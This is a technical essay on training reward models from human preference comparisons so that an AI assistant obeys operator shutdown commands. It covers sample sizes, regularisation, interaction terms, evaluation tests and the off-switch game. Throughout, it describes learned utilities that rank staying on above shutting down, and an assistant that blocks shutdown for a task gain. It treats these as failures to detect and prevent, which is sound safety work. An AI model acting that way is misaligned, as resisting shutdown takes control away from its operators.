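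A developer could go further and assume that obedience is worth the same under both commands, as it is in the utility function of Benavoli and colleagues. Comparisons from ordinary sessions would then determine the margin for shutdown sessions too, even if the dataset had no shutdown sessions. But the data should test that assumption, and such a dataset couldn't. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* explains that if an option's features never vary, their effects can't be separated from its utility. If every record has a command to stay on, then "obeys the command" and "stays on" describe the same acts, so no model fitted to those records can separate the value of one from the value of the other.

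### How many answers in each cell

Suppose the operator obeys her own command in 95% of same-task comparisons, by picking the act that matches it. The fitted gap between obeying and disobeying is then $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. This looks comfortably larger than the largest task gain, which is 2, but the estimate has a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N p (1-p)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of obedient choices. With 20 comparisons, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is 0.93. With 200, it is 2.31, so only the larger sample shows that the margin exceeds the task gain. (The formula is rough for 20 comparisons, but an exact method gives a limit of about 1.1, which is still too low.)

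About 91 comparisons would raise the lower limit to 2, which would be enough if the developer knew the task gain. But the task gain is also an estimate. If the only evidence for it is that people prefer a refund to a refusal in 88% of same-state comparisons, the developer needs about 132 comparisons of each kind, or 264 in total, to show that the margin is larger than the task gain.

Conflict comparisons answer the question more directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an operator with a margin of 2.94 will prefer a refusal that obeys to a refund that disobeys in 72% of cases. The developer needs only 22 such comparisons to show that the true share is above 50%. All these sample sizes assume that the sample matches the expected shares exactly. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the developer needs about twice as many comparisons.

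The prediction of 72% may be wrong. It implies that an operator who wants the assistant off would give up the shutdown for a refund more than a quarter of the time, which is strange for an emergency stop. The 5% of comparisons in which she chose disobedience may be slips of attention that occur at the same rate whatever is at stake. She would then also choose obedience in 95% of conflict comparisons, and the margin calculated from those would be 4.94 instead of 2.94. Same-task comparisons cannot distinguish a weak preference from a strong one with occasional slips, so a developer who collects only those is assuming that human errors follow the Bradley-Terry model.

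Sometimes the operator makes no exceptions in the comparisons collected. If her true exception rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in $N$ independent comparisons would be $0.99^N$, which falls below 5% at $N = 299$. It therefore takes about 300 comparisons without an exception to bound the rate at 1% with 95% confidence. A single exception raises the requirement to 473. Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 comparisons with no exceptions. These counts assume independent answers, so 300 answers from one reviewer, or from near-copies of one complaint, provide much weaker evidence.

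If operators command a shutdown in 1% of sessions, a developer who samples sessions at random needs about 30,000 comparisons to get 300 from shutdown sessions, and those 300 are spread over three cells. With three ways of handling the complaint and random pairs, one in five comparisons from shutdown sessions is a conflict comparison, so getting 300 in that cell takes about 150,000 comparisons in total. With a hundred ways of handling the complaint, getting 300 in the same-task cell takes about six million.

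### When regularisation returns a rare context to the majority

Smaller samples cause another problem, because developers usually add a penalty that keeps the fit from following a few records too closely. Suppose a developer first fits the pooled gap $g$ in favour of switching off, then lets the gap in shutdown sessions differ from it by $\delta$. The penalty on this deviation is $\frac{L}{2}\delta^2$, where $L$ is its weight. If all $N$ same-task comparisons from shutdown sessions favour switching off, the fit minimises

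$$\frac{L}{2}\delta^2 - N \ln \sigma(g + \delta).$$

The slope is zero when $L\delta = N\,[1 - \sigma(g + \delta)]$. At the point where the learned gap $g + \delta$ changes sign, $\delta$ equals $|g|$ and $\sigma$ equals ½, so the sign changes only if

$$N > 2L|g|.$$

When a tenth of the comparisons come from shutdown sessions, the pooled gap is −2.2, and with $L = 1$ the threshold is 4.4 comparisons. After four unanimous comparisons, the learned utility function still ranks staying on above shutting down when the operator has commanded a shutdown. A fifth reverses the ranking. The table shows the learned gap for other sample sizes and penalties.

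| Unanimous comparisons | $L = 0.1$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | −1.40 | −2.11 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0.13 | −1.77 |
| 20 | 3.52 | 1.49 | −0.81 |
| 300 | 5.91 | 3.88 | 1.86 |

Even with 300 unanimous comparisons, the gap ranges from 1.86 to 5.91, depending on a setting that has nothing to do with the operator. At 1.86, a system would still block a shutdown to turn a refusal into a refund. Without the penalty, unanimous choices would push the gap up without limit. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) restates a rule Ford proved in 1957, that a unique finite best fit requires a chain of wins from every option to every other. The comparisons here don't meet that condition because the disobedient acts never win.

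Conflict comparisons also help here. In the same-task cell, raising the gap above 2 takes 36 unanimous comparisons at $L = 1$. If the task utilities are already known, nine unanimous conflict comparisons between a refusal and a refund are enough, because the fit cannot predict the operator's choice until the gap exceeds the task gain. The exact size of the gap still depends on the penalty.

Some training programs minimise the average loss over all records instead of the sum. If such a program uses a penalty weight $\lambda$ on a dataset of $T$ records, then $L = \lambda T$. The sign changes only if the share of shutdown comparisons exceeds $2\lambda|g|$, so collecting more data in the same proportions makes no difference. When 1% of comparisons come from shutdown sessions, the pooled gap $g$ is −4.60 and $\lambda$ has to be below about 0.0011. If the penalty is stronger, the assistant ends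 up with the majority's preference, however large the dataset is.

### Stratified collection, reweighting and active selection

Stratified collection sets a quota for each cell. Six cells with 300 comparisons each require 1,800 in total, far fewer than random sampling requires. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models for language models that use software tools, applies a similar idea to an existing pool of comparisons. It groups them by source and strength of preference, takes every comparison from the smallest group, and spreads the remaining quota as evenly as possible over the others. This gives rare groups as much weight as the pool allows, but it can't add new comparisons to them.

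To enlarge a group, the developer has to ask people new questions. The developer can show reviewers more of the logged shutdown sessions, or show them ordinary sessions and tell them that the operator has commanded a shutdown. If the dataset omits the command, this oversampling would shift the pooled gap. Once the command is an input to the utility function, the developer can ask about shutdown as often as necessary. Rawat contrasts this control over the data with the position of an analyst who receives a fixed log and cannot change how people produced it.

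Reweighting is an option for that analyst. If each of 20 shutdown comparisons counts 15 times, the penalised fit treats them as 300, and the penalty no longer returns the assistant to the majority's preference. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) calls reward modelling an ideal testbed for such weighting because preference data are noisy and come from many sources. It reports that the weighting works on real human preferences in several settings. But the weights add no information. If 19 of the 20 choices were obedient, the lower confidence limit is still 0.93, and the one slip also counts 15 times. Reweighting also can't fill an empty cell, because there are no records to weight.

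Active selection uses the current fit to choose the next comparison. Liu and colleagues explain that the information in a comparison depends on how much the two options' features differ and on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first option wins. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.20 for the conflict comparison with $p = 72\%$, and 0.05 for a same-task comparison with $p = 95\%$. Active selection would favour conflict comparisons, which agrees with the sample sizes above.

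The selection rule can fail because $p$ comes from the model. A utility function fitted to pooled data with 1% shutdown comparisons predicts that switching off will win a same-task comparison 1% of the time, so the factor is only 0.01. If the command isn't one of the model's features, the model makes the same prediction for shutdown sessions, and the rule skips the comparisons where the model is most wrong. The rule will select those comparisons only if the command is a feature and its effect is uncertain.

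Liu and colleagues also describe D-optimal design, which chooses the set of comparisons that maximises the determinant of the total information matrix. The determinant is zero if the data give no information about one of the parameters, so a D-optimal design collects information about all of them. For a utility function with a separate gap for each command, it splits same-task comparisons equally between the two commands, even if operators hardly ever order a shutdown, which is the same as stratified collection with equal quotas. This requires a pool of candidate questions that includes shutdown comparisons.

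### Why recording the context is not enough

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* treats an empty cell as a problem of causal inference. To predict what people would choose in a given context without further assumptions, every comparison must have some chance of appearing in that context. This condition, called overlap, can't literally be met for language, because most possible answers never appear in any dataset. A weaker version requires only that every combination of the relevant features, such as the quality of the handling and the assistant's final state, can appear. It works if those features capture everything that affects people's preferences.

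The paper tested what happens when overlap fails. It used the version of the HH-RLHF dataset in which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added labels by the opposite standard, and gave the reward models the labeller's objective (helpfulness or harmlessness) as an input. In one training set, labellers with each objective saw only their own type of prompt, so two of the four combinations of objective and prompt type had no examples. All three models scored just under 55% on those two combinations, where chance is 50%, even though the training data recorded each labeller's objective. Accuracy rose as the researchers added examples of the missing combinations.

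Limited overlap also causes harm. In a second experiment, the researchers scored UltraFeedback answers for truthfulness and instruction-following and varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training data.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
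| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changes, so a developer who tests only on held-out data from the same source would not notice the problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

Shutdown data could easily have the same flaw. Operators may switch an assistant off mainly when it is handling a complaint badly, so the logged shutdown sessions would contain many refusals and few refunds. A model could then attribute the operator's choices to the refusals instead of the command. Randomly assigning how the complaint is handled under each command removes this correlation. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* calls randomised experiments the gold standard and recommends targeted collection over passive logging, although it notes that overlap is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Data from several environments can sometimes make up for missing overlap.

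### What coverage theory adds

Theorists have studied how much of the possible behaviour a dataset must cover before a system can learn to act well from it. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes how the requirements became weaker. Early results assumed that the data cover everything any policy might do, while later ones assume only that they cover what a single good policy does.

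For shutdown, the weaker requirement of covering one good policy is enough only if the system also avoids acts that the data don't support. A good policy always obeys, so a dataset of only obedient acts covers it completely. But that dataset contains no evidence that disobedience is worse, so the fitted utility may give a high score to a disobedient act that nobody compared. A system that picks the highest-scoring act therefore needs data from the same-task and conflict cells, which contain the disobedient acts.

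Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compare collecting all the data at once with collecting it in rounds. They measure coverage by a number $C$, which is large if the features of the answers that the system should learn to give vary much more than those in the data. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner with a fixed dataset needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. If the developer retrains the language model after each batch and collects the next batch from its new answers, coverage improves with every round. The total then falls to about

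$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln \frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $R$ limits how far the model may have to move from its starting point. With $C = 100$, $R = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 900 comparisons instead of 10,000, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. The result holds for a simplified class of models with Bradley-Terry choices. In experiments on practical alignment tasks, collecting in rounds also did better than using fixed data.

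Collecting comparisons in rounds would not make shutdown commands more common, however. Each round draws new answers but takes its prompts from the same distribution, so a command that appears in 1% of prompts appears in about 1% of every batch. $C$ doesn't reflect this rarity, because it compares the data with a target policy that faces the same prompts. The rarity affects a different constant, the smallest variance of any combination of features under the target policy. A feature that matters in only 1% of prompts keeps this constant at or below 0.01, and the number of comparisons in the guarantee grows in inverse proportion to the constant.

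Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that avoids the problem. Half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed optimal design that chooses the prompts as well as the answers. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on $C$ or on the smallest variance. The guarantee still averages over normal use, weighting each error by how much the feature varies there. The overall error can therefore be 0.1 even when the error in a feature with variance 0.01 is 1. A developer who cares about shutdown as much as ordinary service needs a separate error limit for shutdown sessions.

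### How the question changes the answer

All these calculations assume that the operator's preference is fixed and that the question measures it without influencing it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this assumption in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle collects points on a grid. Participants learned the rules and then chose between pairs of short paths. A path can be judged by the points the vehicle earns along it or by the quality of the vehicle's decisions, since a path that has earned little so far may lead towards a large reward. The researchers tried to move people towards one standard or the other without changing the rules.

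| Change | Participants in each group | Moved towards points earned | Moved towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's value on the chosen standard | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to use the standard | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train them in one game, then ask about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people towards judging by points earned, while asking which reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage a third standard significantly moved people towards judging by good decisions instead. The groups were small and the effects of wording modest, but the results show that a developer can't assume what a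 new question will measure.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports a similar effect with ratings. Fifteen people rated how harmful two requests were, each in two wordings with the same meaning. The average rating changed by 17.7 points out of 100 between wordings, though the change was statistically significant for only one request.

Conflict comparisons are probably the most sensitive to wording. A reviewer may lean toward the refund if asked "Which reply handles the complaint better?" and toward obedience if asked "Which reply follows the operator's instructions?" The developer needs to ask what the reviewer wants the assistant to do, all things considered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system. Reviewers who know the purpose of the data may therefore choose obedience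 more often than an operator would in a real session.

A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of error. If all 300 reviewers choose obedience under one wording, the 1% bound applies only to that wording, and another might produce exceptions in 5% of cases. The developer can check for this by randomly assigning reviewers in each cell to one of two or three wordings and recording which one each reviewer saw. Using one wording for shutdown commands and another for commands to stay on would make it impossible to separate the effect of the command from the effect of the wording.

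## Training and testing a utility that depends on context

A developer who has enough comparisons under both commands still has to fit a utility function that uses the command. If the command enters the model in the wrong way, the developer will get the same pooled utility as before. If nobody recorded the command, the developer can try to infer it from the choices, but most methods for this detect differences between people, not changes from one hour to the next. The figures below for the complaint assistant are calculated from the Bradley-Terry model, not taken from published results.

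### Giving the command to the model

A reward model built on a language model takes text as input, so the developer can add the command to that text, for example by putting the line "The operator has told the assistant to shut down" before the complaint. Both answers in a comparison get the same line, because the operator compared them under one command. If the dataset omits the command but the session logs contain it, the developer can look up the last command given before each comparison.

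When the command is rare, even a small error rate in the logs can greatly distort the learned utility. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions with one same-task comparison each, 100 of them under a shutdown command, and the log wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,900 as shutdown sessions. This adds 99 ordinary sessions to the 100 real shutdown sessions. An operator who always prefers the obedient act then appears to prefer switching off in only 100 of 199 "shutdown" comparisons, and the learned gap is 0.01. The developer should therefore check by hand the sessions that the log marks as shutdowns.

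### Why the command has to interact with the shutdown variable

Suppose the developer computes the utility as a weighted sum that includes the shutdown variable $a$, the command $a^*$ and their product:

$$u = w_1 a + w_2 a^* + w_3\, a a^* + v(x).$$

Under any one command, the utility of switching off with handling $x$ minus that of staying on with handling $y$ is

$$w_1 + w_3 a^* + v(x) - v(y).$$

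The term $w_2 a^*$ cancels because it adds the same amount to the utility of both acts. A model that includes the command as a feature but lacks the product therefore learns the same gap, $w_1$, for both commands. The best fit sets this gap to the pooled value, as if the command were missing.

With the product, the gap in favour of switching off is $w_1$ under a command to stay on and $w_1 + w_3$ under a command to shut down. A shutdown margin of 3 corresponds to $w_1 = -3$ and $w_3 = 6$, which gives gaps of −3 and +3.

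A neural network can form such a product by itself if it reads the command and the answer together, but not if it computes a separate score from each and adds them, however large the parts that compute those scores are. Even a network that reads both together may learn to ignore the command if few training records require it.

### What an additive structure saves and assumes

*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) uses a more general form, in which every feature of the context multiplies every feature of the answer:

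$$u = c^\top \Theta\, \phi.$$

Here $c$ lists the features of the context, $\phi$ lists those of the answer, and the matrix $\Theta$ holds one weight for each product. For the complaint assistant, $c$ could contain a constant and the command, while $\phi$ contains the shutdown variable and a score for how well the assistant handles the complaint:

| | Weight on switching off | Weight on task quality |
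|---|---|---|
| Under either command | −3 | 1 |
| Added under a shutdown command | +6 | 0 |

The zero expresses the assumption that the operator's task preferences are the same under both commands. If a developer fixes the zero in advance, the utility is additive and only its shutdown term depends on the command. The rare shutdown sessions are then needed only to estimate the +6, because ordinary sessions determine the other weights.

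Those sessions also have to provide the evidence that the zero is right. Suppose that under a command to stay on, people prefer a refund to a request to return the product in 730 of 1,000 same-state comparisons. Under a shutdown command they do so in only 15 of 50, perhaps because a refund takes longer. The additive model has to use one utility difference for both groups, so it predicts that people prefer the refund 71% of the time in each.

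To test the assumption, the developer lets the task difference vary with the command and checks how much better the model fits. Here the log-likelihood rises by 18.9. Twice that gain is 37.8, far above 3.84, the usual 5% threshold for one extra weight, so the additive model is wrong. A result below the threshold would support the additive model only weakly, because with only 50 shutdown comparisons, the share who prefer a refund has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which could hide a real difference.

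### An experiment with explicit context

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) includes the context in a reward model's input. The study simulated a robot arm that carries a cup, a block or a utensil near a stove, a laptop or a person. How much the distance to the stove matters depends on the stove's heat, and how much a cup's angle matters depends on how full the cup is. The model received 23 numbers describing each scene, with no labels to identify the two that represented the context.

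The researchers split learning into two steps. They first asked questions about one feature at a time, such as which of two scenes better respects the distance to the laptop, and allowed "equally" as an answer. From these answers they trained a small network for each feature that adjusts the feature's value to the scene. If the stove is off, for example, every distance from it should get the same value. They then used ordinary preference comparisons to learn a weighted sum of the adjusted features, so only these few weights have to change when people's priorities change.

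The comparison methods learned a shared representation from general preference comparisons for 1 to 50 sets of priorities. All methods got 100 initial comparisons if the context affected one feature and 300 if it affected all three. The researchers then taught each method ten new sets of priorities and measured how often it ranked pairs of scenes correctly. The researchers' method needed about a tenth as many preference comparisons to reach the same accuracy, and it was up to 15% more accurate with only five to ten comparisons. Its lead was smaller when the context affected all three features.

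Part of this advantage comes from information the other methods lacked. The questions specified the feature, and in the one-feature experiment the simulated user also identified which feature depended on the context. Twelve people then taught the method their own preferences for two features. They rated the adjusted features as closer to what they wanted than the unadjusted ones after only 25 questions, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. Six participants agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and the other six had five different views.

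The method failed in some contexts that the randomly chosen scenes covered poorly. For instance, it didn't learn that distance to the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off, even though its input always included the stove's heat.

A developer could use the same kind of question for shutdown by showing a reviewer two sessions with different commands and asking in which one the assistant better followed its command. The answers would teach the model an "obedience" feature that combines $a$ with $a^*$. They wouldn't show how much obedience is worth compared with a refund, so the developer would still need conflict comparisons.

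### Inferring groups when nobody recorded the context

If the logs don't contain the context, a developer can assume that annotators fall into a few hidden groups, each with its own utility function. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) describes an algorithm that fits one utility function per group and assigns each annotator to the group whose function makes their choices most likely. A developer can alternate these two steps until the groups stop changing. A mixture model works the same way but gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each group.

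Learning how preferences differ between annotators requires several comparisons from each annotator and a record of who made them. Shashidhar and colleagues used a public dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which includes annotator IDs. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model, together with a list of 16 numbers for each of 21 annotators, then divided the annotators into two groups by how similar their lists were. A single reward model for all 21 annotators predicted 52.1% of held-out choices correctly, while separate models for the two groups predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

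These differences are too small to show much. The paper gives no margins of error and doesn't give the pooled model's accuracy for each group, so one group may just have been easier to predict. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary. The developer also has to choose the number of groups, and the groups the method finds may reflect a taste for short summaries rather than the context that matters.

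For shutdown, the developer could group sessions instead of annotators, since the command usually stays the same within a session. Suppose 1% of sessions have a shutdown command and the operator picks the obedient act in 95% of same-task comparisons. Each choice of "off" multiplies the odds of a shutdown session by 19. The probability is 16% after one such choice, 78% after two and 99% after three. The developer could therefore infer an unrecorded command from three comparisons per session.

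This calculation assumes that both utility functions are known. An algorithm that has to learn them from a mixture with 1% shutdown sessions would probably divide the sessions by some other factor that explains more of the choices. The algorithm also doesn't label the groups, so the developer needs a few sessions with known commands to find out in which group users wanted the assistant off.

### Adapting to a person from a few examples

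Groups are a coarse description if every person has somewhat different preferences. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a model that takes a few of a new person's choices as input and predicts the next one without retraining. For each example pair $l$, let $\phi_l$ be the difference between the two answers' features, and let $z_l$ be 1 or −1 depending on which answer the person chose. The model averages the products and applies a matrix $U$ that it has learned from many other people:

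$$P = \sigma\!\left(m^\top U \phi_q\right), \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l \phi_l,$$

where $\phi_q$ is the feature difference of the new pair and $N$ is the number of examples.

This model can provably keep making errors on some people, however many examples it gets. Suppose there is only one feature. If a person's utility difference between two options is 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time and $m$ is 0.46. If the difference is 4, she picks it 98% of the time and $m$ is 0.96. The preference is four times as strong, but $m$ only about doubles. If $U$ is correct for the weaker preference, the model therefore estimates the stronger one as 2.09 instead of 4, and predicts that she picks the better option 89% of the time instead of 98%. With several features, this compression can also distort their relative importance.

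Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough for adapting to new people, even with expressive models, but their proof covers only a single simplified attention layer. The layer's error comes from applying one fixed linear rule to everyone. Given enough data, ordinary logistic regression on the new person's choices would recover a utility difference of 4 from the 98% choice rate.

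Their remedy is to record how long people take to decide. In a standard model of decision-making, the utility difference is proportional to the average choice (coded as 1 or −1) divided by the average response time, so it no longer passes through the S-shaped curve. They tested this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on simulated people and on 42 participants who chose between pairs of foods. The food results here use 16 examples per new person:

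| Data | Input | Accuracy on people similar to the training set | Accuracy on different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Simulated | Choices and response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food | Choices only | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Food | Choices and response times | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Response times helped most with people unlike those in the training data, but in the food experiment the model also used each participant's own ratings of the foods, which an ordinary preference dataset doesn't contain. The theory averages the responses of several people known to share the same preferences. Response times can also be hard to measure reliably outside a laboratory.

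### Whether the model uses the examples

A common alternative is to include a user's earlier comparisons in a reward model's prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether the user's choices affect these models' predictions. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the user's history without changing the answers, so that the history described someone with the opposite taste. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed.

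The models did use the history in some way. On one dataset, adding it raised the training accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, from 48% to 97%. But accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%, so the model had probably learned shortcuts, such as recognising users by the questions they asked. A developer who looked only at the training accuracy would have concluded that the model had learned to use the context.

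Wang and colleagues propose a method called P-TTT, which stores the user's choices in the model's weights. For each pair in the history, it updates one weight matrix $W$ by

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, \mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{k}^{+} - \mathbf{k}^{-})^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{k}^{+}$ and $\mathbf{k}^{-}$ are the network's internal descriptions of the chosen and rejected answers, $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction linked to higher scores and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Answers that resemble the chosen one then score higher, and those that resemble the rejected one score lower. The model learns in training how to make use of these updates.

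Let $M_0$ be the difference in score between two new answers before the updates, and $\Delta$ the change that the updates cause. Wang and colleagues prove, for a single block of the network, that swapping all the labels turns $M_0 + \Delta$ into $M_0 - \Delta$. The ranking therefore reverses only if $\Delta$ is larger in size than $M_0$, the model's general leaning. In their experiments, 78% of the correct predictions changed after the swap. P-TTT also had the highest accuracy on all three datasets, shown here for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

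| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| History in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuning a few weights per user | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Variational preference learning, which recovered all four groups of annotators in a toy problem, did no better than chance on two of these datasets. All the users were simulated, and the models had only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, so larger models may make better use of a history in the prompt. A plainly worded command is much easier to use than a preference spread over many examples, so the 14% does not estimate how often a reward model would ignore such a command.

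### When annotators differ in reliability

Another group of methods assumes that everyone has the same preferences but some people report them less reliably. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply one shared utility by a scale that depends on the annotator's characteristics $x$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(s(x)\,[u(A) - u(B)]\big).$$

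An annotator with a large positive scale nearly always picks the option with the higher shared utility, and one with a scale of zero guesses. An annotator with a negative scale tends to pick the worse option.

Their algorithm alternates between improving the utility weights with the scale fixed and improving the scale with the utility fixed. The developer has to fix part of the scale in advance, because doubling every scale and halving every utility would give the same predictions. The proof that the algorithm finds the right values also assumes that it starts close to them and that there is only a weak statistical link between the two sets of weights.

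Liu, Lu and Sun applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, whose 1,500 annotators had answered questions about themselves. Estimated reliability was higher than the reference group's for people who were somewhat familiar with language models, and lower for people who were unsure whether they had used one directly. Reliability here means how well the shared utility predicts a person's choices, so someone with unusual tastes and firm opinions would also get a low score.

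They then used the fitted utility to choose the best of several candidate answers, ranking them either by estimated utility or by the lower end of its confidence interval. A separate reward model gave higher scores to the answers chosen using the lower end in 17 of 20 comparisons, though by at most about 3%. Both rankings used the same fitted utility, so this result supports caution about uncertain scores but doesn't show that modelling reliability helps.

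A reliability scale is the wrong tool for shutdown, even if the command is one of the characteristics in $x$. The scale would have to be negative under a shutdown command to reverse the preference between on and off. But the scale multiplies the whole utility, so it would also reverse the preference for refunds over refusals, and the assistant would give customers the worst service whenever it was about to switch off. In the matrix form used earlier, a scale requires the second row to be a multiple of the first, but (6, 0) is not a multiple of (−3, 1). The model would also classify an operator who wants the assistant off as someone who gives adversarial answers.

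### A command is not a type of person

Most of these methods treat the hidden context as fixed for each person. This works for a student's family income, which is the same in every conversation. But an operator may want the assistant on at four o'clock and off at five. Her annotator number, age and estimated type don't change between those times, so a utility that depends only on them ranks on and off the same way at both.

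A longer personal history doesn't solve this. If 1% of her comparisons come from shutdown sessions, there is an 82% chance that a random history of 20 comparisons contains none. A model that adapts perfectly to such a history will predict that she wants the assistant on, and it will be most confident in this prediction for the operators with the most consistent records. Examples from the current session would be more useful, but operators won't want to answer several comparisons before they can switch off a machine.

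She shouldn't have to, because her command already expresses her preference. As Benavoli and colleagues put it, if she says "shut down", she means she prefers the assistant to shut down. Inferring hidden types can help a developer repair an old dataset by estimating which command applied in each session. The trained model should then receive the actual command as an input.

### How 98% accuracy can hide the failure

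Developers usually judge a reward model by the share of held-out comparisons that it ranks correctly. The following invented results are for two models tested on 10,000 same-task comparisons, 1% of them under a shutdown command:

| Command | Comparisons | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on | 9,900 | 9,798 (99.0%) | 9,405 (95.0%) |
| Shut down | 100 | 2 (2.0%) | 95 (95.0%) |
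| **All** | **10,000** | **9,800 (98.0%)** | **9,500 (95.0%)** |

Model A's overall accuracy is $(9{,}798 + 2)/10{,}000 = 98\%$. The shutdown comparisons make up 1% of the total, so getting all of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point. A developer who picks the model with the higher overall accuracy picks A, which ranks staying on above shutting down in 98 of the 100 cases where the operator wants the assistant off.

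Reporting accuracy separately for each command exposes the problem. The unweighted average of the two accuracies is 50.5% for A and 95% for B. B's higher average still doesn't show that it uses the command. If operators mostly shut the assistant down during angry complaints, B could have learned to rank switching off first whenever a customer is angry.

### The change-the-command test

To find out whether the command itself determines the ranking, the developer changes the command and nothing else:

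1. Choose a task and two acts, one that leaves the assistant on and one that switches it off.
2. Score both acts with a command to stay on, then score them again with a command to shut down.
3. Count a success only if the obedient act scores higher both times.

A model that responds to the customer's anger instead of the command will fail, because the customer is equally angry both times. If the model ranks staying on higher under both commands, it would block shutdown, and if it ranks switching off higher under both, it would cause shutdown. A model that reverses its ranking in the wrong direction has learned to disobey, so the developer has to count only correct reversals.

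If the assistant ends up in the same state whichever act it takes, changing the command shouldn't affect whether a refund ranks above a refusal, unless the developer has found that people's task preferences depend on the command. Rewording the command without changing its meaning shouldn't affect any ranking.

The developer should repeat the test with wordings that the training data don't contain, such as "we're done for today, switch yourself off". The test should also include similar phrases with different meanings. "Don't shut down yet" is a command to stay on, and "shut down this customer's account" is part of the task. Splitting the records at random would put the same wordings in both the training set and the test set, so the developer has to choose some wordings and keep every record that contains them out of training. The developer should also keep some tasks out of training, for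 example by training the model on product complaints and testing it on travel bookings.

Large task gains need a test of their own. Let $g_0$ be the model's gap in favour of switching off under a command to stay on, and $g_1$ the gap under a command to shut down. If staying on improves the task by $G$, the ranking reverses correctly only when

$$g_0 < G < g_1.$$

Suppose the gaps are −3 and 1.86, where 1.86 is the value a strongly penalised fit gave after 300 unanimous comparisons. The model passes every same-task test ($G = 0$). It also passes when staying on turns a request for the product's return into a refund ($G = 1$), but fails when staying on turns a refusal into a refund ($G = 2$). Raising $G$ until the reversals stop measures the shutdown margin in units of task utility. Negative values of $G$ can be used in the same way to measure the margin for commands to stay on.

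A developer using a language model can look for hard cases by generating many replies to the same complaint, then comparing the highest-scoring reply that disobeys with the lowest-scoring one that obeys. Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes about 300 successes without a failure for each variation of the test, because successes on familiar wordings are not evidence of success on unfamiliar ones.

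An assistant can fail even when its reward model passes testing, because training may lead the assistant to take actions that nobody scored. The developer should therefore run the trained assistant twice on each task, once with each command, and record whether it ends up on or off each time.

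## Whether the system's uncertainty makes it defer to the human

An operator knows whether she wants the assistant on or off. If the assistant left that choice to her, a utility function that left out her command would do no harm, because she would supply the missing fact. Some researchers have argued that a system will leave such choices to people if it is unsure what they want. The argument is sound under its assumptions, but those assumptions don't hold when the dataset leaves out the command.

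### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the argument its standard form. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know exactly what the action's utility $U$ to a human would be. It can act immediately without consulting her, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to maximise her utility.

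Suppose the complaint assistant is considering a refund. It estimates an 80% chance that the refund is worth 2 units to the operator and a 20% chance that it is worth −3. (These numbers are invented.) Acting at once has an expected utility of $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1$. If the assistant waits and she always decides correctly, she stops the refund exactly when it is worth −3, so waiting has an expected utility of $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$. The extra 0.6 is the value of the information in her decision.

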